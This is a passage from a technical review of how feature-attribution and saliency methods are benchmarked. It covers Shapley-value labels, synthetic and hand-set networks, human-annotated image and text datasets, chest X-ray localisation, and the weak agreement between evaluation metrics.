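| Known features | Conditional | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
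| x₁ only | 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 2 × 2.4 + 3 = 7.8 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| **Shapley value of x₁** | ½[2.8 + (5 − 7.8)] = **0** | **2** |
| **Shapley value of x₂** | ½[7.8 + (5 − 2.8)] = **5** | **3** |

Under the conditional rule, x₂ gets all the credit, although the model gives x₁ twice the weight. When x₂ is 3, the expected value of x₁ is 2.4. The actual value is only 1, and this shortfall cancels the credit x₁ would otherwise get. For any correlation ρ, the conditional values are 2 − 2.5ρ and 3 + 2.5ρ, while the independent ones stay at 2 and 3. Knowing the distribution removes the estimation error from both pairs but doesn't determine which pair to use as the label.

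Liu and colleagues define their metrics with conditional Shapley values, although their library can also compute independent ones. They trained a neural network on non-linear data with ρ = 0.5 and correlated each method's scores with the true Shapley values. SHAPR, a version of SHAP for dependent features, reached a correlation of 0.93. Ordinary SHAP, run in a version that assumes independence, reached 0.81, and LIME 0.71. SHAPR's lead is good evidence that it approximates conditional Shapley values well, but not that it describes the network better, because a label computed with independent filling would have favoured ordinary SHAP.

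### A benchmark with a label for every row

In May 2026, a benchmark for tabular data appeared together with a new attribution method. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated tables of 5,000 rows and 20 features, in which only the first five or six features affect the class. Each of three classes has a score, and a row belongs to the class with the highest score after some random noise. In the interaction task, the scores are

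s₀ = x₀x₁ + x₂

s₁ = x₃x₄ + x₅

s₂ = x₀x₃ + x₁x₄

Another task uses weighted sums, and a third uses non-linear terms such as sines and squares. Each row's label comes from the true score of its class. In the linear task, a feature's true attribution is its weight times its distance from its average. In the two non-linear tasks, it is the gradient times the input. Katakam then takes the absolute values and scales them to add up to 1.

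The table gives the average rank correlation with the label, followed by the share of attribution on noise features. A uniform attribution would put 75% on noise in the first two tasks and 70% in the third.

| Method | Linear | Sparse non-linear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.70, 17% | 0.36, 62% | 0.23, 63% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 16% | 0.51, 41% | 0.47, 50% |
| Gradient × input | 0.52, 30% | 0.40, 46% | 0.43, 54% |
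| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 7% | 0.52, 24% | 0.53, 40% |

LIME did well on the linear task and poorly on the other two, as expected of a linear approximation. The low correlations on the non-linear tasks are partly due to the scoring. In the interaction task, a row of class 0 has only three features with a nonzero label, and the other 17 are tied at zero. A method that gives every feature a slightly different score can't reproduce the ties, so its rank correlation can't exceed 0.62 even if it ranks the three important features perfectly. The limit is 0.76 for the linear task and between 0.52 and 0.62 for the sparse one, so SHAP's 0.51 on the sparse task is closer to the highest possible score than it seems.

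A more serious problem is that the rows and classes don't determine the importance labels. A row belongs to class 0 because s₀ is higher than s₁ and s₂, so x₃, x₄ and x₅ also affect the decision, but their label is zero. Subtracting s₀ from all three scores would leave every row in the same class, so a network trained on the data would be the same. But the score for class 0 would then always be zero, so every feature would be labelled zero for rows of that class.

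### When the label is a method's own formula

AGOP-IxG belongs to the same family as the label, since it multiplies the input by a gradient after using the training data to remove directions in which the network's gradients are usually small. Methods that define importance differently can lose points on this benchmark even if they are right by that definition.

One score in the sparse task is sin(x₀) + x₁². Take a row with x₀ = π/2 and x₁ = 1, so each term equals 1, and assume that the features are symmetric around 0 with a variance of 1. Applying three methods to the score itself, so that the network's errors play no part, gives these shares of credit:

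| Method | x₀ | x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (the label) | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from the average | ½ | ½ |
| SHAP, averaging over the data | 1 | 0 |

The sine is at its peak, so its gradient is zero and the label assigns zero attribution to x₀. SHAP compares each term with its average over the data, which is 0 for the sine and 1 for the square. The square equals its average at this point, so SHAP assigns zero attribution to x₁. This is correct by SHAP's own definition, but the benchmark would score it as completely wrong.

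Sharing a formula doesn't guarantee a good score, however. Plain gradient times input did worse than SHAP on all three tasks, probably because the network's gradients are noisier than those of the true score. The filter in AGOP-IxG must account for much of its success. But reducing noise doesn't always make an attribution more faithful to the network. Katakam reports 100% accuracy on the training data, although random noise had changed the class of some rows. The network must have memorised those rows, and it may have used the 14 or 15 noise features to do so. In that case, a method that gives those features less credit looks better than it should. In a ROAR test on two real datasets, none of the five methods clearly won, and AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset.

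The same pitfall affects other benchmarks. For the 2023 image classifier, Brandt and colleagues pass credit back through the layers and, for patterns that support the class, multiply it by the input. On their overall measure, Integrated Gradients scored 0.94, gradient times input 0.90, and the plain gradient 0.60. Brandt and colleagues point out that darkening pixels, as Integrated Gradients does with a black reference, is ideally suited to classes that require a pattern to be present.

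Evaluation scores without labels can favour a method in the same way. To compute its monotonicity score, XAI-BENCH adds features in order of importance and compares the size of each change in output with the next. breakDown, which chooses features greedily by their effect on the output, did best on this score but worst at matching the true Shapley values. Its correlation with them was −0.13, slightly below that of random scores. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise an older benchmark for tables that was designed around LIME, on the assumption that LIME's explanations are correct, but their own small-step labels for tables favour the gradient.

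Evaluators can reduce the problem by scoring only what the competing definitions agree on. If the features are independent and the model never uses one of them, all the definitions in the table above give that feature zero credit. If two features are interchangeable and have the same value and reference, they should get equal credit. Such checks can't rank two methods that divide an interaction differently, but they can reveal errors such as DeepSHAP's opposite signs for pixels of the same colour and the error in Captum.

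### Do hand-set networks resemble trained ones?

Zhang and colleagues made their networks about as large as small trained ones, though networks of similar size may behave differently. One of their designs has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, compared with 10 layers and about 1.2 million weights in a small standard image network.

The colour detector responds only when a pixel is within one unit of an exact shade of orange. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the grey background to the orange pixel, and the detector stays at zero for the first 99.7% of the way. Unless the calculation uses hundreds of steps, it may sample the last 0.3% only once. A trained network is more likely to respond gradually as a pixel becomes more orange, so a gradient method could do badly on this detector and still work on ordinary networks.

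The results from XAI-Units also suggest caution. On the hand-set networks, Integrated Gradients had three times the error of Shapley sampling for cancellation and no error for interaction. On trained networks, the differences between the two methods were smaller than the variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads a cancellation over many units, so its gradient doesn't vanish as completely. But the trained networks also made errors, and the labels still came from the intended rule, so part of the change may be due to labels that no longer fit the networks.

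Zhang and colleagues concede that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. They argue that if a method is supposed to work on any network of a certain type, one counterexample is enough to refute that claim, while passing the test proves little. This is valid, but most users only need a method to work on trained networks. A failure on the test network matters to them if its cause also exists in trained networks. This is true of Grad-CAM, which fails because it gives each pattern a single weight, as it does on any network.

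To look for such causes, Zhang and colleagues applied the same methods to VGG16, a network trained on ordinary photographs. Changing the reference input again changed which objects Integrated Gradients highlighted, and DeepSHAP again gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This suggests that the failures aren't limited to networks with hand-set weights. But two similar pixels may really have opposite effects in a trained network, and VGG16 has no known correct attributions to check this against.

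## Regions and words marked by people in real data

A network trained on ordinary photographs has no list of correct attributions, so many evaluators ask people to supply one. Annotators draw a box around an object, outline a tumour or underline the phrases that justify a verdict, and an attribution map scores well if it highlights the same places. This requires no planted features or special network. But the annotators don't know what evidence the model uses, so agreement with their marks measures plausibility, and it measures faithfulness only if the model happens to rely on what they marked.

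### The pointing game

The simplest test uses only the highest point of a map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it as the pointing game. The evaluator chooses a class of object that is in the picture, computes a map for that class, and counts a hit if the highest point falls on an object of that class. The score is the percentage of hits for each class, averaged over all classes. The map doesn't have to cover the whole object, and the network doesn't have to predict that class.

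The paper used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC, which has boxes around objects, and 40,137 from MSCOCO, which has outlines. In a difficult subset, the object covers less than a quarter of the photograph and at least one other kind of object is present. The table gives the scores for one network, GoogLeNet, first on all photographs and then on the difficult ones. Excitation Backprop, the paper's own method, passes credit back through positive weights only. Its contrastive version also subtracts the map for "not this class".

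| Method | PASCAL VOC | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Always pointing at the centre | 69.5%, 42.6% | 27.7%, 19.4% |
| LRP | 72.8%, 50.2% | 40.2%, 32.7% |
| Deconvolution | 74.3%, 49.4% | 35.7%, 27.9% |
| Gradient | 79.3%, 61.4% | 42.6%, 36.3% |
| Class activation map | 80.8%, 61.9% | 41.6%, 35.0% |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1%, 72.3% | 53.8%, 48.3% |

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so always choosing the center point scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC without using the picture or the network. LRP did worse on another network, scoring 68.1%. The paper also widened every label by 15 pixels on each side to be fair to coarse maps. In a 224×224 pixel picture, this margin turns a 30×30 box into a 60×60 one, which makes a random point four times as likely to hit.

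*Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) noted that the centre of the image scores well and proposed a stricter version of the pointing game. This version keeps the highest-scoring pixels that together hold a chosen percentage of the map's total importance, and counts a hit only if that whole area lies inside the box. The "energy-based" pointing game is another name for attribution share. According to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), researchers still widely use both the energy-based game and the original.

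A deeper problem is that the pointing game can count a correct attribution as a miss. In one of the 2016 paper's failure cases, the map for "sink" peaked on the faucet, and the paper explains that the two objects often appear together. If the network has learned to infer sinks from faucets, the map correctly shows what the network relied on.

### A boat that the network barely uses

Suppose a photograph consists of ten patches: three of boat, five of water and two of sky. In the training photographs, boats were always on water, so the network's score for "boat" is 1.8 for each patch of water plus ⅓ for each patch of boat. The total is 10, and 9 of that comes from the water. Because the contributions add up, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give the right attribution if a missing patch counts as zero.

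We can compare this faithful map with one from an object detector, a separate program that finds boats and puts a 1 on each image patch that shows part of a boat.

| | Faithful map | Detector's map |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution share on the boat | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Highest point on the boat? | No | Yes |
| Network's score after deleting the map's top three patches | 4.6 | 9 |

The detector did not use the network and would produce the same map for a network with random weights, yet its map scores better in both comparisons with the human label. The last row ranks the two maps correctly. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends running both kinds of test, because a map that describes the classifier well but misses the human box can reveal that the classifier has learned something unexpected.

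Marking an object with a box instead of an outline also changes the score. If the box around the boat includes two patches of water, the faithful map's share inside it rises from 0.1 to (1 + 3.6)/10 = 0.46, although neither the network nor the map has changed. The share for a map with equal scores everywhere rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Scores based on boxes are therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how much of the image the boxes cover.

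### Eight annotated image collections

For *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) brought together eight datasets with about 56,000 images. They trained two convolutional networks on each dataset and tested six attribution methods. The table gives the best method on one of the networks, ResNet-18, by two scores. Overlap is the Jaccard index of the highlighted and labelled pixels.

| Task | Images | Label | Best overlap | Best pointing score |
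|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 5,000 | Regions drawn by annotators | Integrated Gradients, 0.34 | RISE, 0.33 |
| Nature or city | 5,000 | Regions drawn by annotators | RISE, 0.54 | Grad-CAM, 0.48 |
| Lung nodules | 5,250 | Radiologists' outlines | Occlusion, 0.15 | Occlusion, 0.29 |
| Pancreatic tumours | 361 | Outlines checked by a radiologist | RISE, 0.12 | RISE, 0.25 |
| Banned items in luggage | 17,654 | Boxes | Occlusion, 0.17 | Grad-CAM, 0.70 |
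| Cat and dog breeds | 7,390 | Outline of the animal | RISE, 0.19 | RISE, 0.37 |
| Actions | 11,511 | Regions from an older dataset | RISE, 0.44 | RISE, 0.43 |
| Objects | 4,318 | Outline of the object | RISE, 0.54 | Integrated Gradients, 0.33 |

For the first two tasks, five annotators marked the regions they thought relevant to the class, and other people reviewed the marks. For the lung scans, up to four radiologists had outlined each nodule, and a nodule counted if at least half of them agreed on it. For pets and objects, Zhang and colleagues used the outline of the whole animal or object as a stand-in, since nobody had marked the relevant regions.

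RISE had the best overlap on five of the eight datasets, and also the best insertion score on five. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as parts of the picture are revealed, starting with those the map ranks most important. This suits RISE, which makes its maps by hiding and revealing parts of the picture.

Some of the figures for Grad-CAM are puzzling. Its average overlap with the objects is 0.50, so on average at least half of the area it highlights must lie on the object. A random point in that area would hit the object about half the time or more, but the point with the highest attribution hits it only 22% of the time. The peaks may fall systematically in the wrong place, but a mistake in one of the two scores is at least as likely. The paper's text also states that Grad-CAM works better than other methods on the two medical datasets, but its table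 shows Grad-CAM with the lowest overlap of all six methods on both.

The tumour dataset may be a real case of the boat problem. The healthy scans come from one archive and the scans with tumours from another, so a network could tell the classes apart by differences between scanners, without using the tumour. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that mixing sources could introduce a bias. If the network relies on the source, Grad-CAM's overlap of 0.06 is not evidence against Grad-CAM. A few images could also change the ranking of the methods on this dataset, because only about 54 were held out for testing.

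### Passages that justify an answer

The best-known collection of human labels for text is *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). It gathers seven datasets in which people marked the passages, called rationales, that support the right answer. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against sources and finding the outcome of a medical trial. The average text length ranges from 16 words in one dataset to nearly 5,000 in another.

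A rationale is usually sufficient to justify the answer, but it may leave out other evidence. Suppose all six sentences of a review praise the film and the annotator marks two of them. If a network weighs the six equally, a perfect attribution gives only a third of its credit to the marked sentences and the rest to sentences labeled unimportant. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had people mark all the evidence in at least part of the test data for the three datasets that needed it.

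Labels can also mark too much. In most of the datasets, annotators marked whole sentences. If a sentence has 20 words and the network needs only three, an attribution that selects exactly those three is correct but covers only 15% of the marked words, so its F1 score is 0.26.

Annotators also disagree with each other. ERASER reports agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its values range from 0.62 to 0.85, which DeYoung and colleagues call substantial or better. But for some datasets they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote. This inflates kappa, so the lower values are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. If three people marked words by tossing a coin, each would match the majority on 75% of the words, and kappa would be (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 rather than 0.

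ERASER scores attributions in two ways. The first is the area under the precision–recall curve against the words people marked. The second is the fall in the model's probability after deleting the highest-scoring words, averaged over several amounts of deletion. The table gives both scores, in that order, for four datasets, and higher is better for both.

| Method | Film reviews | Fact checking | Common-sense questions | Sentence pairs |
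|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.42, 0.13 | 0.24, 0.04 | 0.61, 0.08 | 0.40, 0.11 |
| Gradient | 0.39, 0.14 | 0.23, 0.06 | 0.59, 0.12 | 0.42, 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.28, 0.19 | 0.29, 0.21 | 0.54, 0.22 | 0.51, 0.44 |
| Random | 0.26, 0.06 | 0.24, 0.03 | 0.59, 0.07 | 0.36, 0.08 |

Attention matched the human marks best on five of the seven datasets, while deleting LIME's top words changed the model's output most on six. On the common-sense questions, LIME matched the human marks less well than random scores did, yet deleting its top words changed the output about three times as much as deleting random ones. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention may be plausible without being faithful. The deletion score favours LIME because LIME is built on deleting words, but that can't explain why LIME's choices differ so much from the annotators'.

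ERASER also includes rationale models, which select passages and give only those to a classifier. One of them classified film reviews with an F1 score of 0.86, although the words it selected barely matched the ones people had marked (word-level F1 of 0.15). Its classifier worked without most of the marked evidence, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model uses a human rationale.

### Chest X-rays

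In medicine, a doctor may use a map to check whether a classifier relied on the diseased area, so evaluators compare maps with radiologists' outlines. The standard benchmark is CheXlocalize, released in 2022 and built on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which provides a human score to compare with the maps' scores.

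The designers tested seven attribution methods on convolutional networks. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its pointing score was 29% lower. On lung lesions, the gaps were 76% and 66%. The maps did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes. Accurate classifiers didn't always produce good maps. The networks detected tubes and other support devices with an AUROC of 0.97, but the map's highest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

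On one finding, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), Grad-CAM's overlap was 128% higher than the radiologists'. Since overlap can't exceed 1, the radiologists' own overlap must have been below 0.44. Two outlines of 100 pixels that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43, so people can disagree this much even when they all looked in the right place. A score of 0.4 can therefore be excellent for one finding and poor for another.

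A low score doesn't show whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. In *XBench*, Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that match images with text, using 12,601 cases and 36 findings, and found signs that the network matters a great deal. The best model pointed correctly at pneumonia in 84% of cases but at pneumothorax, which is air around the lung, in only 6%. Models that classified the X-rays better also pointed better, and the relationship was strong (R² = 0.92). A map that misses the disease may therefore accurately reflect a model that hasn't learned to find it.

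A badly placed saliency map might be a sign that a prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions by each model, including some on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from Stanford, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. The figure for radiologists was 88.8%.

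Images from a new hospital come without outlines of the disease, so Chapagai and colleagues used a cruder measure of plausibility. They divided the share of attribution that falls on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers, the same calculation as the watermark's relative importance. They then used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to test how well this measure separates correct positive findings from false ones. They compared it with the network's confidence, measured as the distance of its output from the decision threshold.

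| Positive findings by the convolutional network | Plausibility of the Grad-CAM map | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Plausibility helped detect errors only in Hanoi, and it helped less than confidence. Even there, adding it to an error detector calibrated at the training hospital made the detector worse. At the training hospital, more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at a given level of confidence, while in Hanoi they were more often right. These results are evidence against using plausible maps as a safety check, but weaker evidence about lesion-level maps, because attribution can fall on the chest and still be far from the disease.

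*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* gives another reason not to judge maps by eye. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused than those of several other methods. But when the evaluators revealed the X-ray in the order given by the map, the prediction recovered less than with a random mask (0.59 against 0.68). The paper advises caution about the test, which may be fair, since partly revealed X-rays are unlike the training data.

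### The case for human labels

The advantage of human labels over planted features is that the inputs are real. A lung lesion has faint edges, varies from patient to patient and sits among ribs and vessels that resemble it. A method that finds watermarks may fail to find a lesion, and only a test on images with lesions would reveal this.

The labels are also the right standard when the user wants the location itself. A radiologist who uses a map to find a lesion quickly doesn't need to know what the network computed. But the map then has to be compared with programs trained to outline lesions, and by this standard the detector in the boat example should rank first.

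The strongest use of human labels is for networks that demonstrably rely on the marked evidence. In that case, the label is model-side as well as human. An evaluator could check this for each image without using any attribution method:

1. Train the network on images with random parts hidden, as in FunnyBirds, so that gaps are familiar to it.
2. Hide the marked region and record the fall in the output. Then hide an unmarked region of the same size. The first fall should be much larger.
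3. Keep only the marked region. The output should stay close to its original value.

The boat photograph fails both comparisons. Hiding the boat lowers the score from 10 to 9, hiding three patches of water lowers it to 4.6, and keeping only the boat leaves a score of 1. An evaluator would therefore discard this label rather than use it to penalise the faithful map.

The second and third steps detect different faults. Suppose a scan shows two tumours, either of which is enough for the diagnosis, and the annotator marked only one. Keeping only the marked tumour preserves the model's output, but hiding it changes the output little because the other tumour remains. The label therefore covers enough evidence for the diagnosis but not all of it, and an attribution that credits the unmarked tumour may be right.

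Masking can also leave a hole in the shape of the lesion, which the network might recognise. A counterfactual edit avoids this by replacing the lesion with realistic healthy tissue, or by adding a lesion to a healthy scan. If the network uses the lesion, either edit should change its prediction. As a control, the same software can be used to edit an unmarked area, which should leave the prediction unchanged. If the prediction does change, the network may be reacting to traces left by the software.

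A label that passes these checks is still coarse. The network may use only the edge of a tumour, and an outline of the whole tumour doesn't show which part it used. For such a label, the share of attribution that falls inside the region is a better measure than overlap, because it doesn't drop when the method leaves parts of the region unmarked.

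## Whether the benchmarks agree, and whether artificial results carry over

The table below lists one benchmark from each of the nine designs, except that rendered scenes have two rows because their labels come from different sources. The evidence column gives the reason to believe the trained model uses the labelled features.

| Design | Source of the label | Input | Evidence | Methods tested | Did well | Did badly |
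|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear data (64 pixels) | Statistical dependence on the class | Artificial 8×8 images | High accuracy, visible weights | Pattern, FIRM, SHAP, LRP, LIME and others | Pattern, FIRM | LIME, permutation importance |
| Simple shapes (XAI-TRIS) | Positions of planted shapes | Shapes on noise or photographs | Accuracy of at least 80% | 16 | None overall | Many, often no better than an edge filter |
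| Pasted objects (BAM) | Outline of the object | Altered photographs | Accuracy falls to chance without the object | Grad-CAM and other gradient methods | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop |
| Planted words (Bastings and colleagues) | Inserted words | Real text with made-up words | At least 99.7% accuracy, against 50% for ordinary networks | Gradient methods, Integrated Gradients, LIME | Gradient norm on BERT | Mean gradient |
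| Watermark control | Area of the watermark | Altered photographs | AUROC falls when the watermark stops predicting the class | 5 | None | All five |
| Graph patterns (ShapeGGen) | Planted houses | Artificial graph | Weak, since other features also predict the class | 8 | SubgraphX | GNNExplainer |
| Rendered scenes (CLEVR-XAI) | Mask of the object in question | Rendered shapes | 98% accuracy | LRP, Grad-CAM and other gradient methods | LRP | Grad-CAM |
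| Rendered scenes (FunnyBirds) | Measured effect of removing a part | Rendered birds | Direct measurement | Grad-CAM, RISE, Integrated Gradients and others | Depends on the network | Gradient × input |
| Hand-set networks (AttributionLab) | The network's arithmetic | Coloured patches on grey | Certain | LIME, DeepSHAP, Grad-CAM and others | Integrated Gradients with a grey reference | DeepSHAP |
| Human labels (Saliency-Bench) | Regions that people marked | Real photographs and scans | None for the marked regions | 6 | RISE | Grad-CAM on medical scans |

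No method does best on every benchmark. Grad-CAM did best on pasted objects and worst on CLEVR-XAI. LRP led on CLEVR-XAI, but it also highlighted watermarks in networks trained without them.

*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, February 2026) reviews benchmarks with artificial labels, including BAM, FunnyBirds and a design that tiles photographs of several classes into a mosaic. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and Cafagna) applies the mosaic idea to text by joining sentences from different classes and comparing the attribution scores with the known class of each sentence. Integrated Gradients was the best overall of six methods on three tasks, but in experiments by Ye and colleagues it was the worst of the gradient methods at finding the decisive example in a prompt.

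Two rows of the table usually differ in the label, the score, the model and the settings all at once, so comparing them can't explain why the winner changed. Comparisons within one benchmark can isolate a cause:

| What changed | Method and data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label: from the planted pattern to nodes with many neighbours | Integrated Gradients on BA2Motif | AUROC rose from 0.78 to 1.00 |
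| Score: from similarity to AUROC | LIME on bird silhouettes | Rank rose from last to first of six |
| Model: from BERT to an LSTM | Gradient norm on the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB | Precision fell from 0.87 to 0.50 |
| Setting: from a grey to a black reference | Integrated Gradients on CLEVR-XAI | Attribution share fell from 0.71 to 0.27 |

The change of reference alone would have moved Integrated Gradients from second to seventh among the nine methods compared earlier on CLEVR-XAI.

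### Agreement between scores

Studies that measure agreement directly have mostly compared scores that need no label, such as removal tests. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) applied 14 attribution methods to 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets and evaluated the maps with up to 13 scores.

Most pairs of scores had low rank correlations, though versions of the same score usually correlated more strongly. On ImageNet, two versions of the deletion score had a correlation of 0.87 when one replaced deleted pixels with the dataset's average and the other with a blur. For the insertion score, the correlation was only 0.54 when one version used the average and the other used random values.

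These correlations don't directly show whether two scores favour the same method, because Gevaert and colleagues computed them for one method at a time and then averaged over methods. Here is an example with two methods, two scores and three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, first score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Method A, second score | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Method B, first score | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
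| Method B, second score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The correlation between the two scores is −1 for each method, the lowest possible, yet both scores favour method A on every image.

Gevaert and colleagues also used Krippendorff's α to measure how consistently each score ranks the methods from one image to the next. α is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. α was low for most scores, so a ranking based on a few images could easily change with a few more. They recommend using scores with a high α, but a consistent score isn't necessarily valid, because one that always favoured the blurriest map could rank the methods identically on every image.

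One of the 13 scores does use a known answer. For this score, an adversarial patch, which is a pattern designed to change the network's prediction, is added to the image. If the prediction changes, the network must be responding to the patch, so the score measures how much the patch overlaps with the highest-scoring pixels. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP clearly beat the other methods on this score, but DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients beat them on some of the other 12. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that granularity explains the difference, since Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP produce coarse maps and the other three methods produce fine ones.

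The largest comparison is LATEC, from Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 methods, 20 scores and three kinds of data (images, 3D volumes and point clouds). Eleven of the scores are meant to measure faithfulness. On images, LRP ranked between 11th and 16th on ten of these and first on the other, sufficiency. Klein and colleagues also compiled the results of 18 earlier studies, which contradicted one another about Grad-CAM.

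For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether its ranks on different scores varied less than random ranks would. The ranks of KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP varied less in a large majority of cases. Those of occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) did in only about 27% of cases, while chance alone would give about 10% at the significance level used. The other 73% don't necessarily show disagreement, because each case has at most 11 ranks and sometimes only three, so the test can miss real agreement.

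Scores can also agree and still mislead. LATEC's three measures of complexity gave nearly the same rankings, but they rated Grad-CAM's smooth blobs as more complex than many speckled maps. All three treat each pixel separately and ignore its position. Klein and colleagues advise caution about these results.

In LATEC, Expected Gradients (also known as Gradient SHAP) was consistently among the best methods on faithfulness and robustness. It averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs from the training data. In the watermark experiment, it gave an uninformative watermark almost as much relative importance as an informative one. LATEC could not have revealed this weakness because it has no known answers or control networks. However, the two studies may have used different reference inputs.

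### Testing the scores with exact explanations

Researchers can also test a score by giving it an attribution they know is right. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) did this with decision trees, which make a prediction by checking one pixel after another. The exact explanation lists the pixels the tree checked for a particular image and weights them by how well each check sorted the training data.

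The images contained circles, squares and crosses on black or textured backgrounds. An earlier paper on this family of datasets, *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), had verified its labels by comparing them with LIME's output. Those labels therefore could not independently test LIME, a problem that decision trees avoid.

The table gives the exact explanations' average scores on three metrics that measure how the output changes when pixels are hidden. The study treats a score of 1 as perfect.

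| Score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 0.22 | 0.23 |

A fourth score, infidelity, should be 0 but averaged 6 on black backgrounds and 86 million on textured ones. The study concludes that none of the four scores is reliable enough for real use. The large difference between backgrounds supports this, since hidden pixels look more out of place on a texture.

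The gap between these results and 1 is weaker evidence. Region perturbation measures the average drop in output, so its best possible value depends on the model. If a tree outputs 0.5 when one pixel is bright and 0 otherwise, hiding that pixel first lowers the output by 0.5, and no explanation can score higher. A tree may also check a pixel that is already black, in which case painting it black changes nothing, even though the explanation is right to include it.

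### Brain scans with artificial lesions

Brain scans with artificial lesions are an intermediate case between coloured shapes and real disease. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, took MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five bright lesions to each slice. The network has to tell regular lesions, which have a compactness above 0.8, from irregular ones, which are below 0.4. Compactness is 4π times the lesion's area divided by the square of its perimeter. It is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square, and 0.38 for a rectangle six times as long as it is wide.

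They started with two versions of the network VGG-16, one pre-trained on ImageNet photographs and the other pre-trained to tell women from men in brain scans. They then retrained each version on the lesion task, updating anywhere from one block of layers to the whole network. They measured the top-k precision of gradient and propagation methods, with k set to the number of lesion pixels.

The networks pre-trained on photographs were more accurate, but among networks with similar accuracy, those pre-trained on brain scans produced better maps with every attribution method. The difference was largest when most layers kept their original weights. Medical researchers often use pre-trained networks because they have few scans, but a benchmark that trains small networks from scratch can't reveal this effect.

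Oliveira and colleagues suggest that leftover detectors for things like cats and dogs interfere with the attribution methods. But the networks pre-trained on photographs may also respond more to the healthy tissue, in which case their maps should highlight it. An evaluator could test this by moving the same lesions to another person's scan and recording how much the output changes.

The label also marks every lesion in a slice, although a network needs only one because they are all of the same type. Suppose a slice has four lesions of 100 pixels each and the network uses one. A faithful map then highlights 100 of the 400 labelled pixels, and the other 300 pixels in its top 400 are chosen from ties. The slice has 72,900 pixels, so breaking the ties at random would add only about one more lesion pixel, and the faithful map would score about 0.25. Oliveira and colleagues noticed that the maps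 generally missed some of the lesions.

They acknowledge that the distinction between round and elongated lesions has no medical basis. They chose it because a "healthy" class would have no region to label. They prefer artificial lesions to doctors' annotations because an expert may overlook a pattern that a network has correctly found, but they recommend testing on annotated scans next.

Results on artificial images do not always carry over even to this intermediate case. Edge filters rivalled the best attribution methods on some tetromino images but failed on the PatternLocal paper's examples of brain scans with artificial lesions. Rankings also differ between benchmarks with more realistic data. Grad-CAM was the best of seven methods on the chest X-rays in CheXlocalize, but it had the lowest overlap of six methods on both medical datasets in Saliency-Bench.

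### When failing an easy test matters

It seems reasonable to expect a method that fails an easy test to fail harder ones too. Haufe and colleagues make this kind of argument when they use two-feature examples to reject methods that credit suppressor variables. In one of their medical examples, the suppressor is age, which is unrelated to the disease but which the model uses to correct a blood pressure reading.

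As with hand-set networks, a failure in a simple case carries over to a harder one if its cause is also present there. For example, a hospital dataset with a thousand columns may still include age and blood pressure, and the extra columns don't change the formula used to calculate the score for age.

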